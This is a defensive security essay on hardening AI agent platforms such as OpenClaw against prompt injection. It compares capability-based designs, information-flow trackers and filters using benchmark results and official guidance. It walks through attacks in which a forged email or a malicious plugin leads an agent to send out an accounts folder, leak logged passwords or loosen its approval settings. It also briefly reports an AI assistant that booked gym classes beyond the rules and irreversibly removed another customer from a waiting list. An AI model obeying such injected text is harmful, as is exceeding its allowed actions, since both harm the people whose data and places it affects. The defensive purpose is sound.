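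The requirement about untrusted text needs a more exact statement. Let P(r, u) be the set of actions that the platform permits when the operator has made request r and the agent has read untrusted text u. The requirement is then

P(r, u) = P(r, u′)

for any two texts u and u′. The web host's email may still decide whether Ruth's backup runs tonight, because her request already allowed for that. It may not add "send out the accounts folder" to the set. A platform that always permits everything satisfies the equation trivially, so this requirement is useful only together with a limit on the task.

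Some other platforms do better on individual requirements. Tracecat's proxy checks most tool calls again outside the sandbox, and ZeroClaw advertises cryptographic receipts for tool calls, which could make changes to the record detectable. Revocation has had little attention. A benchmark of OpenClaw and two related platforms, described below, covers 24 kinds of attack, but none tests revocation.

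### Requests that carry their origin

The single policy check that Suwansathit and colleagues propose requires each request object to keep its history as it passes between components. For Ruth's backup, the object would list the script, the laptop, her numeric Telegram ID, the session, and the texts the model had read, including the web host's email.

OpenClaw has built a small part of this for messages between agents. The record holds the kind of origin and, optionally, the session, channel and tool that the message came from. The code that builds memories skips these messages, so an instruction from another agent does not later appear in memory as something the user wrote.

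To prevent forgery of the origin field, the gateway has to fill it in itself, much as it has to take a client's scopes from its own record. Suwansathit and colleagues write that outsiders cannot forge the field because OpenClaw accepts only three values for it, but a forger could supply one of those three.

Even with complete labels, a tool call doesn't show which input prompted it. To be safe, the platform would have to treat everything the model writes as influenced by everything it has already read. Once the model had read one email from a stranger, every later action would count as untrusted, and the platform would have to block them all or ask Ruth about each one.

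### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, avoids this by planning before it reads any untrusted text. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program. For Ruth, the program would search her mailbox, check whether the host has announced maintenance for tonight, and if so, run the backup and post in Slack. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the answer. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks before each tool call whether the call may use data from those sources.

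The 2026 survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* describes this as isolating control flow (the choice of steps) from data flow (the movement of values between steps). The forger can influence a value but can't add a step.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains what CaMeL adds to a sandbox. If a sandbox lets the agent send mail, an injected instruction can still send out private data in a plausible email. CaMeL can refuse that email because of where its contents or recipient came from. The paper also criticises CaMeL's use of restricted Python for plans, because features such as dynamic typing and exceptions make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

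Later designs track influence in different ways. Fides gives data labels for integrity (how far to trust the source) and confidentiality (who may see it), and enforces rules about them while the agent runs. In the usual form of this method, a result is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy input:

integrity of result = lowest integrity among the inputs.

The rule is safe but can quickly mark nearly everything as untrusted. Agent-Sentry uses a narrower check, which is whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive arguments of a tool call. Twin Agent has one model explore untrusted content and pass short hints to a second model that holds the privileges.

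*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares its own tracker, NeuroTaint, with Fides. In 40 test cases, untrusted data affected which action the agent took, as when the host's email decides whether the backup runs although none of its words appear in the command. NeuroTaint caught 37 of these cases and Fides caught 17. In 140 harmless cases where the data had no such influence, Fides raised 94 false alarms and NeuroTaint raised one. But NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 cases in which several sources covered similar topics, while Fides wrongly flagged 9. An agent that reads five emails about one maintenance window might often trigger such false alarms.

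*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that these defences often rely on human approval when an action breaks a rule. False alarms therefore usually lead to an approval prompt, and a tracker that raises many of them would bring back the prompts that people stop reading. The paper also notes that tracking can slow an agent considerably.

### Capabilities and exact approvals

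A capability is an unforgeable permission for one named action, such as running one version of the backup script on Ruth's laptop, once, before midnight. The agent's current authority over the laptop is broader and covers any command the model produces. A narrow delegated token similarly limits what the agent can do at an outside service, but it usually permits a type of operation rather than a single request.

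Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, built a system around this idea. Their example is an agent that reads an invoice and sends it to someone for approval:

1. A trusted component stores the invoice and gives the model a reference number with a short summary, such as the vendor, the amount and the due date.
2. The model plans with the summary. It can pass the reference number on but cannot use it to open the invoice.
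3. When the model proposes sending the invoice, the trusted component adds the verified caller and session to the request. A policy engine then approves or refuses that exact request.
4. A separate executor, the only program that can reach the mail service, verifies the approval, replaces the reference number with the invoice and sends it.

The approval is tied to the request by a keyed code of the kind that services use to sign webhooks:

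code = HMAC(secret key, action + caller + session + inputs + context).

The context includes the recipient and the document's version. If a manipulated agent changes the recipient or the document after approval, the executor computes a different code and refuses to send. It also refuses an approval that is old or already used. These checks close the gap between time of check and time of use for both the request and the document's contents.

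The reference numbers protect against a different failure, in which the agent leaks a secret before taking any outside action. When Ma and Schmid removed them and kept the executor, secrets appeared in messages between agents in 5 of 24 attacks, up from none. Removing the executor's check instead caused no leaks of this kind but would have left a hijacked agent free to act. In a separate test that assumed an attacker already controlled the agent's software, the executor refused all 25 forged or altered requests and accepted all 4 legitimate ones.

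The summaries are a weaker point. Fixed rules shorten each text field to 512 characters, replace addresses and account numbers with placeholders, and remove certain suspicious markers. The forger's sentence to Ruth would fit within 512 characters, so SecureClaw doesn't prevent the model from reading an injected instruction. It relies on the policy engine to refuse the resulting action.

### Policy, revocation and logs

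The remaining requirements concern where the platform's components run. An agent with shell access can change anything its account can change, so the policy, the key and the executor should be under a separate account at least, and preferably on a separate machine. Suwansathit and colleagues add that changes to approval settings should not use the same route as ordinary commands to nodes.

For revocation to work, the executor has to record which person and device each running process belongs to. When Ruth removes her lost phone, the executor can then stop the phone's processes, cancel its unused capabilities and delete the nightly job it created. The executor could also let her choose which tasks may finish, which OpenClaw doesn't currently do when she removes a device.

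A log should be stored where the agent can add entries but can't change them or read the whole log. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, found that the gateway's log stored tool calls with their full arguments, including any passwords, in a file the agent could open. In one of their attacks, a harmless-looking request makes the agent read the log and reveal a password from an earlier task.

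The log also has to record what led the agent to act. Eykholt and colleagues report that the proprietary products they tested did not always record the agent's intermediate steps. In those cases, an investigator could see that a command ran but not what the agent had read just before. Recording the origin of each request object would supply some of that information.

### The forged email in this design

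Suppose Ruth's platform combined these parts. She sends her usual request, and the planning model writes the program before anything opens the mailbox. The policy engine then issues three capabilities that expire at midnight: one to search for mail about maintenance, one to run the current version of the backup script on the laptop, and one to post a fixed sentence in the team's Slack channel.

The forged email contains a request for everything in the accounts folder. The model that reads it has no tools and can return only "yes" or "no" when asked whether there is maintenance tonight, so it cannot request the folder even if the email completely deceives it.

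If another flaw let the attacker control the agent's software, he could request the folder directly. The executor would refuse because the agent has no capability for reading it or for sending mail, and would record the attempt in a log that the agent cannot edit. A second forged email asking the agent to loosen its approval settings would also fail, because the agent has no capability for changing them.

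Several kinds of harm remain possible:

- The forger can make the model give the wrong answer. A false "yes" wastes a backup, while a false "no" means that Ruth has no backup when real maintenance goes wrong.
- If Ruth asks the agent to include the host's explanation in the Slack post, the forger's words reach her colleagues from a bot they trust, perhaps with a link to a false login page.
- If she asks the agent to use a new backup address from the email, the platform should ask her to confirm it, but she may still approve the forger's address.
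- A malicious plugin that runs inside a trusted component is on the wrong side of all these checks.

Ma and Schmid's results are consistent with this. In one of their tests, four of 629 attacks succeeded, all using actions that the policy allowed. Three involved either missing context or a target chosen by the attacker, and the fourth applied a permitted action to the wrong object. A more detailed policy, which someone would have had to write, might have stopped them.

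### The cost in completed tasks

Ma and Schmid compared five configurations on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks and injection attacks. All five configurations used GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed during attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 70% | 47% |
| IPIGuard | 15% | 65% | 52% |
| DRIFT | 2% | 60% | 53% |
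| Faramesh | 23% | 61% | 48% |
| SecureClaw | 0.6% | 61% | 57% |

SecureClaw failed at about one in eight of the ordinary tasks that the unprotected agent could complete. During attacks it completed more tasks than the unprotected agent, probably because the injected instructions did not divert it. Speed was a smaller problem, since a policy check took about 15 milliseconds and a call to a language model typically takes half a second to two seconds.

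SecureClaw can recover part of the loss by suggesting a safe alternative from a fixed list when it refuses an action, such as saving an email as a draft. On 50 tasks from another benchmark, ASB, this raised completion from 70% to 86%, and no attacks succeeded. On the full ASB set, none of 2,000 attacks succeeded with any of five further model versions, so the protection does not seem to depend on one old model. The share of tasks completed ranged from 84% to 94% across these versions.

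### Experiments on hardening OpenClaw

*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter to OpenClaw as it stands, between the model and its tools. The filter lets known safe commands through, looks for suspicious intent and known attack patterns, and asks a person to approve risky calls. The paper tests 47 attacks with each of six models.

| Model | Blocked by OpenClaw and the model | Blocked with the filter added |
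|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 19.1% |

The choice of model mattered far more than the filter, which added 2 to 17 percentage points. These gains may be slightly overstated because Shan and colleagues added newly blocked attacks to the first column. An attack that failed without the filter but succeeded with it would not have lowered the result. The researchers also didn't measure how many ordinary tasks the filter disrupted. The filter judged each tool call separately, so an attack divided into innocent-looking steps could pass.

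Without the filter, the six models blocked an average of about 45% of all these attacks. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) gives OpenClaw's average as 17%, but that figure covers only attempts to leave the permitted folder.

Niu and colleagues tested complete platforms with 406 attacks, run in copies of the real software. They planted marked passwords, searched nine output channels for them, and checked whether attacks changed the agent's memory or decisions. They tested OpenClaw 2026.3.12, NemoClaw, and SeClaw, a stripped-down OpenClaw variant with a sandbox, audits of skills and memory, and rules about information flow. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

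| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 67.2% | 68.5% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 45.1% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% |

SeClaw helped the two GPT models greatly and the others very little. With Claude Opus 4.6, attacks on memory and settings succeeded more often on SeClaw (31.7%) than on OpenClaw (10.0%), which the model's average does not show. Niu and colleagues attribute a similar decline in security with Gemini 3.1 Pro to a change in how the agent sends notifications. On OpenClaw, the model wrote them as free text and often left passwords out. SeClaw's notification tool has a required field for the message body, and the model put the password there.

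Some of SeClaw's improvement came from removing features. Malicious plugins bundled with skills succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, whichever model was in use, because their code runs without going through the model. They never succeeded on SeClaw, which doesn't load such plugins. SeClaw also has fewer settings, which ruled out 6 of the 10 attacks on configuration. Its memory checks lowered the success rate of the attacks they were meant to stop by only about one percentage point, and its filter for incoming text by six. A list of a platform's defences is therefore weak evidence of how well it is protected.

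Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, studied installations with several agents. An attack compromised one agent with probability 0.24. With seven agents, any of which could trigger an action alone, the probability rose to 0.86. Seven independent chances would give

1 − (1 − 0.24)^7 ≈ 0.85,

so the extra agents mostly just gave the attacker more attempts. Policy checks and command filtering lowered the probability of compromise by 0.10. They also reduced the researchers' measure of task usefulness from 0.93 to 0.89 and raised the median delay from 420 to 468 milliseconds.

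These experiments used different attacks and models, so their percentages are not directly comparable. But the filters helped only modestly, while the largest reductions came from making an action impossible, either by removing a feature or by giving a separate program sole control of it.

### OpenClaw's formal models

A formal model can cover every sequence of events in a simplified version of the system, while tests can only try particular attacks. OpenClaw's developers wrote such models in TLA+, a language for describing a system's possible states and the steps between them. A program called TLC then explores the states and looks for one that breaks a stated rule.

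One rule limits how many pairing requests can be pending. Suppose the limit is three and two requests are waiting when two more arrive together. If the gateway checks the count for both before it saves either, both pass and four are waiting. OpenClaw's *Formal verification (security models)* lists two models of this rule. In one, checking and saving are a single step, and the limit holds. In the other, which is deliberately faulty, they are separate steps, and TLC should find a sequence that exceeds the limit. Other models cover exposed gateways, commands on nodes, mentions in groups and the separation of conversations.

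The public can no longer check this work. An earlier edition of OpenClaw's *Formal verification* page reported that GitHub could not find the separate repository that held the models. The current edition has withdrawn the instructions for running them until someone confirms a new location. In their February review, Eykholt and colleagues listed formal verification as a defence for six parts of OpenClaw, but noted that the repository had been removed or retracted and that the details were unknown.

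Even with the models available, a successful check would apply only to the model, not to OpenClaw's code. OpenClaw acknowledges that the two can drift apart, and its automated tests do not run the models when the code changes. According to the earlier edition of its documentation, private conversations were separate by default. In the current edition, they share a session by default, which is how Omar could learn about Ruth's letter. A model of the earlier rule could have passed every check without matching the platform Ruth was running.

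The listed rules also don't meet the hardest requirement, because none of them tracks a stranger's text through the language model to a tool call. One rule does keep an event's identity attached when the gateway splits the event into several messages, which is a first step towards recording origin.

### Official guidance

The most detailed official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the American agencies, announced it on 1 May. It is aimed at organisations and not at people like Ruth, but much of it matches the requirements above:

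- Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, and authorised commands should carry signatures.
- A central service should check identity and permission for every request, because an approval given at startup can be out of date when an attacker uses it.
- Access should cover only the resources, operations and time that a task needs, and should end when the task does.
- Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to logs, and a person should review any request to delete a log.

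The guidance is weaker on untrusted text. It recommends setting a clear hierarchy of instructions in the prompt, filtering for injected text and considering how trustworthy each source is. These measures mostly depend on a model or a filter recognising an attack, and Niu and colleagues found that SeClaw's filter achieved little. The guidance also recommends explicit control flows that keep an agent within its authorised objectives, which is closer to CaMeL, but it doesn't explain how to build them. It recommends ways to interrupt a running task, but doesn't require the task to stop automatically when access is revoked.

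It compensates by advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. Ruth's agent, which reads her mail and can run any command on two computers, is well outside that advice.

In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) extended similar advice to individuals after a report about a gym's booking system. An AI assistant had reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not undo the removal. No attacker was involved. Limiting the task would have helped here too, since booking a class does not require permission to change someone else's place on the waiting list.

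Both NIST's October principles and the multinational guidance cover agent identity, temporary access and protected records, but NIST's principles concentrate on identity. Zheng and colleagues report that China's national computer emergency team issued an alert about a specific product, warning that OpenClaw poses serious security risks.

### Whether strict limits make an agent useless

People want an agent partly because they don't want to plan every step. Ruth might ask hers to "deal with whatever the web host needs", and no one can plan the steps before reading the email. An agent that has to fix its plan in advance must refuse the request or ask questions. SeClaw's users likewise lose a type of plugin that OpenClaw's users have.

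The measured costs give this objection some force. Suppose one task in 100 meets an attack, and apply Ma and Schmid's AgentDojo results to 1,000 tasks. SecureClaw would lose about

990 × 0.093 ≈ 92

ordinary tasks and prevent about

10 × 0.308 ≈ 3

successful attacks. Ruth would put up with about 30 failed tasks for each attack prevented. With a current model that attackers rarely hijack, there would be fewer attacks left to prevent, and the ratio could be several hundred to one unless the loss of ordinary tasks also fell.

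One reply is that leaking files is a worse failure than refusing a task. When the agent refuses a task, Ruth can usually do it herself, but she can't get an accounts folder back once it is on a forger's server. The assumed rate of attack may also be too low, because forgers have more reason to write such emails as more people connect agents to their mailboxes.

The limits need not apply equally to every action. Searching, summarising and drafting can stay flexible as long as the results go only to Ruth. Sending files to new recipients, running commands and changing settings can require a capability. This would probably save many of the lost tasks, although Ma and Schmid's figures do not show how many.

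Open-ended requests can also run in two stages. The agent first reads the email with no power to act and tells Ruth what the host seems to want. She then approves a specific plan, and the platform issues capabilities for it. This adds one message to the exchange, and Ruth has to judge whether the request is genuine.
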